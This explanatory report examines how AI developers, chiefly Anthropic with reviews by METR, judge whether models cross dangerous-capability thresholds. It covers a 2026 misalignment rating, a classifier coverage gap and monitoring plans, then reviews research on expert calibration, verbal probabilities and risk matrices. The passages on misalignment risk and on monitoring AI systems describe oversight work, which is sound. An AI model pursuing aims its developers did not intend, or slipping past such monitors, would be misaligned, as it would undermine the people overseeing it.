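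These decisions were more cautious than the one about Opus 4.6, but they also depended on judgement. No company can rule out a capability with certainty, so someone must decide how much doubt to accept. Anthropic thought it had too much doubt to rule out the biological weapons capability in Claude Opus 4. Nine months later, it was confident enough to rule out the research capability in Opus 4.6, even though almost a third of the staff it surveyed had at first declined to choose "unlikely". The evidence about Opus 4.6 may have been stronger, but without a stated limit such as the 2% in the example, outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence or the burden of proof changed between the two decisions.

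Anthropic and OpenAI were able to take precautions and still release all three models, with added safeguards. A company might find it harder to admit doubt if that meant shelving a model it had spent a year building.

### Why correct decisions do not prove good judgement

Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but someone who guessed would also have been right about half the time. Measuring how often a company's experts are right would require many determinations whose correct answers later became known, including some that the experts got wrong. A handful of case reports is too few for that. They can show that a method had a particular flaw, such as an answer scale that stopped at 50%, but not how often that flaw leads to a wrong decision.

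The precautionary cases provide even less of a check on developers' judgement. If nobody uses ChatGPT agent to make a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, the system may never have been capable enough, or nobody may have seriously tried. OpenAI's decision would look sensible whichever was true. The opposite error could also stay hidden, because a company that wrongly clears a model may see no harm for years.

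The public knows about the missing answer in the Opus 4.6 survey because Anthropic invited a review, shared the details and let METR publish them, although it could have vetoed publication. A company that ran a worse survey and invited no review would appear to have fewer faults. Anthropic's unusually long list of known problems is therefore not evidence that its judgement is worse than its rivals'.

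### The Risk Report of August 2026

In its second Risk Report, published in August 2026, Anthropic corrected its own earlier assessment, which developers rarely do. The company had discovered an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, an automated filter that screens for dangerous requests. It then changed its earlier rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons to a worse one, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary with the same name as the report. The original rating relied partly on a safeguard that was not working as the experts believed, so better estimates of the model's abilities would not have caught the mistake.

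Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that they questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low. The reviewers of Opus 4.6 had also been more confident in the company's conclusion than in its methods.

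Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction, because models had saturated its best tests of the relevant tasks. By then its policy also included a threshold for a doubled pace of progress, so the company had to judge how fast its whole research effort was moving as well as what a single model could do.

Anthropic wrote in August that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated from the report's figures that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could not have known that the estimate was within 2% of the threshold, a margin far smaller than the error in measurements of research progress.

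METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. Anthropic should have treated the threshold as met if the rule required ruling out a crossing, but not if it required proof of one.

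### How fast Anthropic's research was moving

METR published a broader investigation the same day, after spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The scores came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. The interval extends well to either side of 2, so the rate of increase may or may not have doubled.

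The result also depended on which models METR counted. METR had data on three powerful models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 without the newest internal models. Anyone who tracked only public models would have seen less acceleration. Many outside experts had also expected less acceleration, including METR's own team and Greenblatt, who had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

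A doubled pace would not cross the threshold if AI had caused little of the increase. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, which METR put at between 1.3 and 3 times overall. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, other causes supplied about 0.2. Progress without AI would then have run at about 1.2, and AI would have multiplied it by roughly 1.6. At the top of METR's range, where the pace is 3, AI would have multiplied it by about 2.1. The threshold is therefore within the range of plausible answers, but above the central one.

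This calculation is only one way of dividing up the credit, and outsiders cannot easily check the 80%. METR's reviewers say in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They add that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

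In informal polls and interviews, staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports. That is four times the limit in the Opus 4.5 survey, yet the measured pace of progress had only about doubled. Both figures could be right, because faster coding does not remove all the other delays in research. Or they may differ because people overestimate how much AI helps them. Either way, a productivity survey is a poor way to tell whether a threshold for the pace of progress has been crossed.

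According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold already looked crossed. Many researchers had leaned the other way about July, but she was considering evidence up to October. Anthropic had not yet announced a decision.

### What Anthropic activated in November 2026

Anthropic disclosed its decision in documents for its stock market listing. On 2 November, the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold, and on 10 November it stated that it had done so. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the decision became more widely known on the eve of the listing, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part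 of its safety policy.

The part of the threshold in question was the test for a doubled pace of progress. The threshold also had a test for whether a model could replace Anthropic's research staff. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, the company wrote on 9 November that the model did not seem close to doing so. It also wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment "uncertain".

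The two statements, made a day apart, are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it either observes or expects. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. Allowing this makes sense because a benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have built the faster-improving models, so a company that waits for the scores will add its safeguards late.

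In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, a change Zinner found by comparing successive versions of the same paragraph. Anthropic's admission is one of the few recorded cases in which a developer has acknowledged that its experts missed the kind of change a threshold is meant to detect.

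The practical consequences are less clear. The policy describes plans to record all critical AI development work, to use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff or AI systems, and to strengthen security and testing. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied and would publish more. It also deleted a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The deletion makes it harder to tell whether any existing model now counts as "highly capable", the label that can trigger a full outside review.

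Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. If it had forecast, say, a 70% chance that the pace would reach twice the baseline by June 2027, outsiders could have compared the forecast with what happened. Without such a forecast, they cannot tell whether the company's experts were well calibrated, even if the acceleration happens.

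## Experiments on the accuracy of expert estimates

Experts in other fields have a longer record of checked estimates than experts who assess AI models. Researchers have asked volcanologists, engineers, public health specialists and money managers to estimate quantities that were later measured. The results show how far experts' confidence exceeds their knowledge, and which ways of collecting and combining estimates improve accuracy.

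### How often experts' ranges contain the truth

Researchers often test experts by asking for a 90% interval, a range that the expert is 90% sure contains the truth. A well-calibrated expert's intervals would contain the truth nine times in ten. Most people's contain it only three to six times in ten, according to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). Researchers call this overconfidence, because the intervals are too narrow for the confidence people place in them.

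Knowing more about a subject does little to reduce overconfidence. McKenzie and colleagues gave the same 40 questions to 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions were about the industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half. When the answer was a percentage, experts' 90% confidence intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. When the answer was a quantity, the experts did somewhat better, at 43% against 36%.

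Other students, asked to predict the results for the percentage questions, expected the experts' intervals to contain the correct answer about 75% of the time. People who consult an expert may therefore get a more accurate best guess but trust the expert's range far too much.

The accuracy of experts' confidence intervals varies by profession. In earlier studies that McKenzie and colleagues review, 90% and 95% intervals from advertising, petroleum and money management professionals typically contained the true value 40% to 60% of the time. Auditors estimating account balances did much better, with 98% intervals that contained the true value 93% of the time. However, the experimenters had trained the auditors in probability and let them revise their answers, so auditing experience may not fully explain the better results.

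Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and the usual explanation is that they get daily feedback. In a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, whose questions also had clear outcomes, thousands of forecasters were overconfident by only about 3%. But fast feedback is not always enough. Professional currency forecasters can check a forecast the next day, yet their 90% intervals for exchange rates a day or a week ahead contained the true rate only about half the time. Exchange rates are hard to predict, and forecasters may remember whether they got the direction right without counting how often the rate fell outside their range.

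Experts' reputations do not reliably predict their accuracy either. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts largely agreed on who would do best, but their rankings were poor predictors of actual performance. Familiarity with a field may even make experts more optimistic. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers more often gave high probabilities of success to studies in their own area, and their forecasts for those studies were, if anything, slightly less accurate. A company that picks its advisers by seniority therefore has little assurance that their probability estimates are accurate.

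### Cooke's classical model

If reputation does not identify good estimators, an analyst can test them instead. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for testing them that he named the classical model. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the formulas.

The analyst first writes seed questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the experts do not. Each expert answers both the seed questions and the questions of interest by giving three values for each quantity. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third.

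These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true answers in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The analyst compares these expected shares, *p*, with the actual shares, *s*, over *N* seed questions:

gap = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The sum runs over the four ranges, and an empty range adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a gap at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means the answers fit the expert's stated probabilities well, and a score near 0 means they almost certainly do not.

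An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also calculates an information score. This measures how much more concentrated the expert's estimates are than an even spread over all plausible values. It does not depend on the true answers.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Calibration affects the weights most because it can vary between experts by a factor of thousands, while information seldom varies by more than a factor of a few. The combined estimate is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The analyst may give no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off, which is usually chosen to give the combined estimate its best score.

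### Three experts and ten seed questions

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from the first section, asks three security experts ten seed questions about past hacking exercises, such as the percentage of practice networks that a team broke into. All three experts give the same middle value for each question and differ only in the width of their intervals, which they centre on the plausible range. The table applies Cooke's formulas without a cut-off.

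| Expert | Width of 90% interval, as share of plausible range | True answers in the four ranges, lowest to highest | Calibration score | Information score | Equal weight | Performance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.683 | 0.226 | 33% | 36% |
| B | 30% | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.314 | 0.794 | 33% | 58% |
| C | 10% | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 1.758 | 33% | 6% |

Expert C's intervals contain five of the ten true answers, which is typical of the experts in McKenzie's review, and C gets almost no weight. Expert B is less well calibrated than A but gets more weight, because B's intervals are half as wide and still contain seven of the ten answers.

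The developer then asks about Heron itself. The capability threshold was a 15% chance that a criminal group with Heron's help breaks into a grid operator's network. Suppose the estimates from experts A, B and C imply a 60%, 70% and 5% chance, respectively, that Heron is above this threshold. The combined chance is 45% with equal weights and 63% with performance weights. A developer that adds safeguards only when Heron is more likely than not to be above the threshold would therefore add them with performance weights but not with equal weights, which give C's estimate more influence.

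The weights are also sensitive to single seed questions. If one more true answer had been just above B's interval instead of just inside it, B's calibration score would have dropped from 0.314 to 0.047 and B's weight from 58% to 17%. The combined chance would have fallen only to 55%, because A and B broadly agree about Heron, but in a more divided panel one seed question could determine the result.

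### Do the weights work on new questions?

*TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2007) reviewed 45 expert panels that had used the method and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of them. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them. The comparison also measured success by calibration multiplied by information, the same quantity used to set the weights.

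Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, addressed the first problem by setting the weights with about 80% of each study's seed questions and testing them on the rest. They did this for every possible split in 33 newer studies. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand. The average advantage in the combined score was 44%, well below the advantage on the questions used to set the weights. In one study, on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, performance weights scored less than half as well as equal weights.

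*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) updates the earlier analysis and covers 49 studies, 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they gave narrower ranges. Their calibration on new questions was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither score is alarming. An insurer setting a price may accept slightly worse calibration in return for narrower ranges, but a company trying not to miss a dangerous capability might reasonably prefer wider ones, so the second problem, the choice of measure, still matters.

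Before either of these tests, *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) examined how well the weights work on new questions. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke also describe a later analysis in which other researchers applied the same approach to 40 studies and found no significant difference.

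Cooke replies that removing questions one at a time biases the test. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin then lands heads five times and tails five times. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast for tails is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the weight of the second, which lowers the combined forecast for the missing tail to 32%. Removing a head has the reverse effect, so the weights always favour the expert who was wrong about the removed question. *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) instead split the questions of 13 large studies in half, used each half to predict the other, and found that performance weights won 20 of 26 comparisons.

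This answers Clemen's test well, but in a study with ten seed questions, the 80% split leaves only two to test each set of weights. It also tests the weights only on other seed questions, although they are meant for questions that nobody can yet answer. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the large validation studies, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Clemen also asked whether the classical model encourages experts to report honestly on each question. The model scores a whole set of answers together, and Cooke defends this with two hypothetical rain forecasters who give the same mix of percentages over 1,000 days. For the first, it rains on 5% of the days given a 5% chance, 15% of those given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. A standard rule that scores each day separately gives the second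 forecaster a better score, while the classical model gives the first a better score because the first's percentages are accurate. The second would be more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but a company applying risk thresholds needs events given a 5% chance to happen 5% of the time, which favours Cooke's approach.

Some experts may score better than others only because of luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers at random among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration should have exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions in about two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Experts in many panels therefore do differ in skill, though the test does not show that ten questions are enough to identify the better ones.

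Williams, Wilson and Wilson note in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weighting avoids. The calibration formula also treats seed questions as independent. If all ten came from one unusual hacking exercise, a single misunderstanding could ruin an expert's score. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for linked questions.

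### The IDEA protocol

The classical model tests experts but does not require them to talk to one another. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a version of the Delphi study developed largely at the University of Melbourne, adds a discussion and can work without seed questions. Experts research each question, answer it anonymously, discuss it, and then answer again anonymously. An organiser averages the second answers. The experts do not have to agree, which reduces the pressure to follow a senior colleague.

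For each question, the expert gives a lowest plausible value, then a highest plausible value, then a best guess, and finally states how likely the truth is to lie between the lowest and highest values. The organiser widens or narrows the intervals to a common confidence level so that the group can compare them. For example, if an expert guesses 20, gives a range of 10 to 30 and is 60% confident in it, the 80% interval runs from about 7 to 33. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level.

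Hemming and colleagues tested the whole protocol on predictions about the Great Barrier Reef. They asked 76 people, randomly assigned to eight groups, to predict 14 measurements that monitoring programmes would soon make, such as water temperature and the number of coral-eating starfish on a particular reef. The groups discussed their first answers by email for ten days. Fifty-eight people stayed for the second round, and 45 of them changed at least one answer.

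The starfish question shows how discussion can help. One participant had entered 60 starfish per survey tow by mistake and corrected it to 0.6. Another realised that the reef was further from the outbreak than they had thought and lowered their guess to 4. A third started from the previous year's count of 0.05 and argued that a tenfold rise was unlikely. The true figure was 0.14, so the third participant was right to doubt a tenfold rise, while the second participant's revised guess was still far too high.

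Group averages almost always beat individual participants, and both individual and group answers improved in the second round. There was no clear link between participants' professional or demographic background and their performance in the first round. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, so the improvement could also have come from extra time or from seeing other people's numbers. There is less evidence from outside the reef study, but it is encouraging. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* reports that IDEA did well against prediction markets in early studies, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop the protocol, reports accurate predictions of which scientific findings would replicate.

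### How much comes from averaging, discussion and weighting

Averaging experts' estimates does the most to correct overconfidence. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the 2020 update failed a standard calibration test that a perfectly calibrated expert would fail one time in twenty. By the same standard, an equal-weight average failed in only one of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined. Averaging helps because individual experts' ranges are usually too narrow, and combining their distributions produces a wider range when they disagree.

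Analysts should average experts' full distributions rather than the endpoints of their intervals. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the full distributions gives weight to both experts' ranges. In the 33 studies, averaging endpoints failed the calibration test 18 times. Hemming and colleagues averaged endpoints in their reef study because their four questions did not ask for a full distribution. An IDEA group may therefore produce ranges that are too narrow even when its best guesses are good.

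Combining experts' full distributions also gives better best guesses than averaging their middle values. Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error from averaging middle values was 1.46 times the error from combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error with performance weights. They describe the second figure as a 65% reduction in error, but dividing an error by 1.65 reduces it by about 39%. Equal weighting alone reduces the error by about 32%, and performance weights reduce the remaining error by roughly a tenth. This further reduction may be overstated, because they appear to have measured the errors on the same seed questions that set the weights.

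The benefit of discussion is the hardest to quantify. In the reef study, discussion cleared up ambiguous questions and caught slips such as the misplaced 60. No formula for combining answers would have corrected that mistake, and averaging would have carried it into the group's estimate.

Performance weights seem most useful when a panel includes a few well-calibrated experts among many poor ones. *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types* describes an extreme case from three African countries. No individual expert passed the calibration test, even after training, but the weighted combination passed in all three.

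### When these results carry over to AI risk

A developer could apply some of this immediately by asking its specialists, before it tests a new model, to predict the model's scores, the share of volunteers who will finish a laboratory task with its help, or the time staff will save in a randomised trial. The answers would arrive within weeks, and after a few models the company would know whose ranges to trust. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 contained no questions of this kind, so the company could not tell which of its sixteen participants were good at such estimates. Cooke and colleagues warn against treating a survey as structured expert judgement.

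Writing good seed questions requires scarce expertise. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* describes a study of an oyster parasite in which two international specialists helped write 15 questions and then could not join the panel because they knew the answers. In a small field such as AI-assisted pathogen design, a company might have to leave some of its best experts off the panel so that they can write the questions.

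The seed questions must also resemble the question being studied. Skill at predicting a benchmark score may be a poor guide to skill at predicting what a terrorist group would do with the same model. Accuracy is even harder to test for rare events. If an expert gives ten different events a 1% chance each, and the true chance of each is 5%, there is about a 60% chance that none of them will happen. Ten seed questions would therefore probably not reveal the error, even though it is large enough to put a model on the wrong side of a risk limit.

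Finally, the experts' skill has to last until the question of interest is settled. A volcanologist's experience of past eruptions should still be useful next year, but a specialist who learned to predict one generation of AI models may be badly wrong about the next, especially if it has an ability that earlier models lacked. A developer would therefore need to write new seed questions for each major model, and to give less weight to old scores whenever the new results surprised its best forecasters.

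## How unguided estimates change decisions

Seed questions and second rounds of answers take time, so a developer might reasonably ask whether they would change its decisions. A poor estimate does no harm if it falls on the same side of the risk limit as the true value. But experiments with clinicians, judges, insurers and readers of climate reports show that unguided estimates can shift substantially for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Given the size of these errors, a developer can calculate how often they would put a model on the wrong side of a limit.

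### How readers interpret "very unlikely"

In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, "very likely" officially means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes a study in which 223 volunteers in Illinois read sentences from an IPCC report and estimated the probabilities the words were meant to convey. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median answer was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

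Some of the test sentences contained double negatives, which may have added to the confusion. The result is still awkward for developers who rate risks in words, because readers like these volunteers might not have noticed a difference when Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low".

Misreadings of this kind are usually closer to 50% than the intended probability, so people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Suppose the specialists assessing Heron call a successful attack "very unlikely" and mean 5%. An executive who reads this as 33% may order safeguards that the specialists thought unnecessary. If the specialists say the safeguards are "very likely" to work and mean 95%, an executive who reads this as 70% will put the chance of failure at 30%, six times the specialists' estimate.

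Official definitions of probability phrases help little unless they are in front of the reader. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 924 members of the public to read statements from US intelligence reports in one of four ways. They measured how much the probability range each reader gave a phrase overlapped with the official range.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range |
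|---|---|
| Words only | 32% |
| Words with a link to a table of meanings | 39% |
| Words with the meaning in a pop-up box | 40% |
| Words followed by the range in brackets | 66% |

Fewer than half of the readers who had a link or a pop-up box used it. If a safety framework defined "unlikely" in an appendix, many readers probably wouldn't look it up either.

The order of word and number may matter too. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, a document for European food safety assessors, people who read "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to think of outcomes at the extreme end of the possible range, or beyond it. When they read "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers fell about evenly on either side of the correct one. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let authors give a narrower range than the standard one, such as "likely (65%–75%)", when their data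 justified it.

IPCC authors disagreed about whether this required a change. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* describes a later survey of 10,000 people in 24 countries, in which only 27% interpreted the phrases as the IPCC intended, rising to 40% when they saw numbers. One IPCC author told the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and raised no serious objection. But people who misread a phrase seldom know it. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication", in which everyone assumes everyone else understands a word as they do.

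Developers worry that numbers would look more scientific than they are. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put numbers beside its verbal forecasts from 2004 to 2011. Its analysts resisted at first because they had the same worry, but they became used to the numbers, which also made them pay more attention to their judgements.

However, a numerical probability is still ambiguous if the event is vaguely defined. In the Illinois study, volunteers gave "likely" a higher value when it described "the most extreme hot nights" than a stated rise in sea level. A specialist who writes that "meaningful" help from a model is "unlikely" leaves both words open to interpretation.

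### How the answer options change the estimate

Asking for a number does not solve the problem if the expert has no firm number in mind. Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, tested 137 forensic clinicians, mostly psychologists, with an average of 12 years in practice. Each read eight descriptions of psychiatric patients and estimated the chance that each patient would harm someone within three years.

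About half of the clinicians used a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The others used a scale with several extra options below 10% and a highest option of "greater than 40%". The average estimate was 41% on the first scale and 19% on the second, even though the researchers counted "greater than 40%" as 70%.

The clinicians' decisions hardly changed. On both scales, they called about a third of the cases dangerous and favoured compulsory treatment in about 35%. They also ranked the cases in almost the same order, so their judgements of which patients were more dangerous were consistent. Slovic and Monahan concluded that the clinicians had used the options as positions on a scale and paid little attention to the percentages.

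This is reassuring for a decision that experts make directly, but not for one that depends on a numerical limit. The average estimate of one patient's risk of violence was 52% on the first scale and 27% on the second. A hospital that detained patients whose estimated risk was above 50% would have detained this patient based on the first scale and released them based on the second. A developer that compares an expert's estimate with a risk limit has the same problem.

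Asking experts for a yes or no would avoid the effect of the scale, but each expert would then choose their own threshold for saying yes. Slovic and Monahan had first tested their questions on 191 volunteers, mostly students. Among those who used the 0% to 100% scale, some switched from "not dangerous" to "dangerous" at an estimate of 30% and others only at 90%. Two people who agreed about the risk could therefore give opposite answers, and there would be no record of why they differed.

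The effect of the scale persisted with more realistic cases and some instruction. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) reports a postal survey in which 409 clinicians assessed summaries of real patients. Those whose scale had more options for low values still gave lower estimates, whether or not they had received instruction in making such judgements. Only 28% of recipients replied, but the low response rate should not have created a difference between the versions of the survey.

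The format can also affect decisions when the probability stays the same. In *Communicating Violence Risk*, clinicians who read that "20 out of 100 patients" like this one would be violent were more likely to keep the patient in hospital than those who read "20% likely". The researchers attribute this to twenty violent people being easier to picture than a percentage.

The effect may be much larger for very rare events. In surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was about 5%. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller, when people first saw examples of rare events, such as a death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute thought that experts who had already formed a view would be less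 affected, but added that there was very little research on forecasts of low probabilities.

The order of the answers may also have affected Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6, where the lowest option covered everything under 50%. A participant who thought automation was improbable, but not improbable enough for the lowest option, might have chosen the second without meaning that the chance was above 50%.

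### Irrelevant numbers and inconsistent professionals

People's estimates also tend to move towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), experienced legal professionals considered a criminal case together with a proposed sentence. Despite their expertise, their own sentences moved towards the proposal, even when it came from an irrelevant source, when they knew it was random, or when they had produced it themselves by throwing dice.

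A later analysis quoted in Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* found that a counter-proposal did little to weaken the anchoring effect of the first number, and concluded that the side that names a figure first has an advantage. It also found that anchoring was somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones.

The first figure in a developer's assessment may come from a draft report or a senior colleague at the start of a meeting. Reviewers can limit its influence by writing down their own estimates before they see anyone else's, as experts do in the IDEA protocol.

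Professionals can also disagree widely without an anchor. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call variation in judgements that should be identical "noise". An organisation can measure it with a noise audit, in which several professionals assess the same cases independently.

Two of the three ran such an audit at an insurance company. The median difference was 55% between the prices its underwriters set for identical policies and 43% between its claims adjusters' payouts for identical claims, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. If the difference is a share of the two underwriters' average, one might charge $7,250 and the other $12,750. In Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, Kahneman recalls that the company's executives had expected a difference of about 10%. The median answer in a survey of 828 senior executives in various industries was also about 10%.

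Criminal judges varied by a similar proportion. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study in which the average sentence was seven years, but two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years.

A noise audit would suit an AI developer because it requires no knowledge of the true answer. The developer could give ten specialists the same test results for Heron and ask each to estimate separately how much it would increase yearly risk. If their answers ranged from 0.1 to 5 percentage points, the decision would depend more on which specialist the developer asked than on which limit it chose. Close agreement would be less informative, since all ten might have made the same mistake.

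No published experiment appears to have tested any of these effects on people who decide whether to release AI models. The closest evidence is in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026), which describes the design of a survey for AI risk experts. The researchers first asked for an estimate of every variable in their risk model, which participants found cumbersome. They then asked for one overall judgement, but participants had to keep too many factors in mind, and the researchers could not tell which factors had driven the answers. A third version had an intermediate level of detail, which participants did not complain about. The researchers did not assign people to the versions at random, so the account cannot show whether the format changed anyone's estimate.

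AI developers' staff may do better than some of the people in the other experiments. Wintle and colleagues found that people who were better with numbers interpreted verbal probabilities more consistently, and making a release decision takes longer than answering a questionnaire. But the clinicians and lawyers were judging cases in their own fields, which were more familiar than an AI-assisted attack that has never happened.

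### Risk matrices can reverse the order of risks

A company that rates likelihood and severity separately has to combine the two ratings. Many industries use a risk matrix, a grid that assigns each combination a rating such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) pointed out that matrices were popular in fields from terrorism to road building, although little rigorous research had tested whether they improved decisions. He also proved that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

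A small invented matrix illustrates how unguided estimates change decisions. A likelihood above 50% counts as high, and so does damage above $5 billion. A hazard is rated low if neither is high, medium if one is, and high if both are.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Damage | Matrix rating | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | $4 billion | Low | $1.4 billion |
| B | 60% | $1.5 billion | Medium | $0.9 billion |
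| C | 15% | $6 billion | Medium | $0.9 billion |

Hazard A has the lowest rating but the highest expected damage. Across these hazards, each extra $1 billion of damage lowers the likelihood by ten percentage points. Any hazard that fits this pattern has an expected damage above $1.25 billion if it is rated low and below $1.25 billion if it is rated medium. So whenever the matrix gives two of these hazards different ratings, it ranks them in the wrong order, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

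Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, notes that ranking errors can occur even when likelihood and severity are unrelated. They become more common when likelihood falls as severity rises. This is a concern for AI risk because the worst catastrophes are usually thought to be the least likely.

Defenders of matrices say the fault lies in how people use them. Talbot (2023), in *What's wrong with risk matrices?*, argues that critics confuse a flawed method with a flawed tool, and that nobody should look at a matrix in isolation. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined Cox's concern using real data on tainted blood, accept that matrices can help people discuss risks and separate high ones from low ones.

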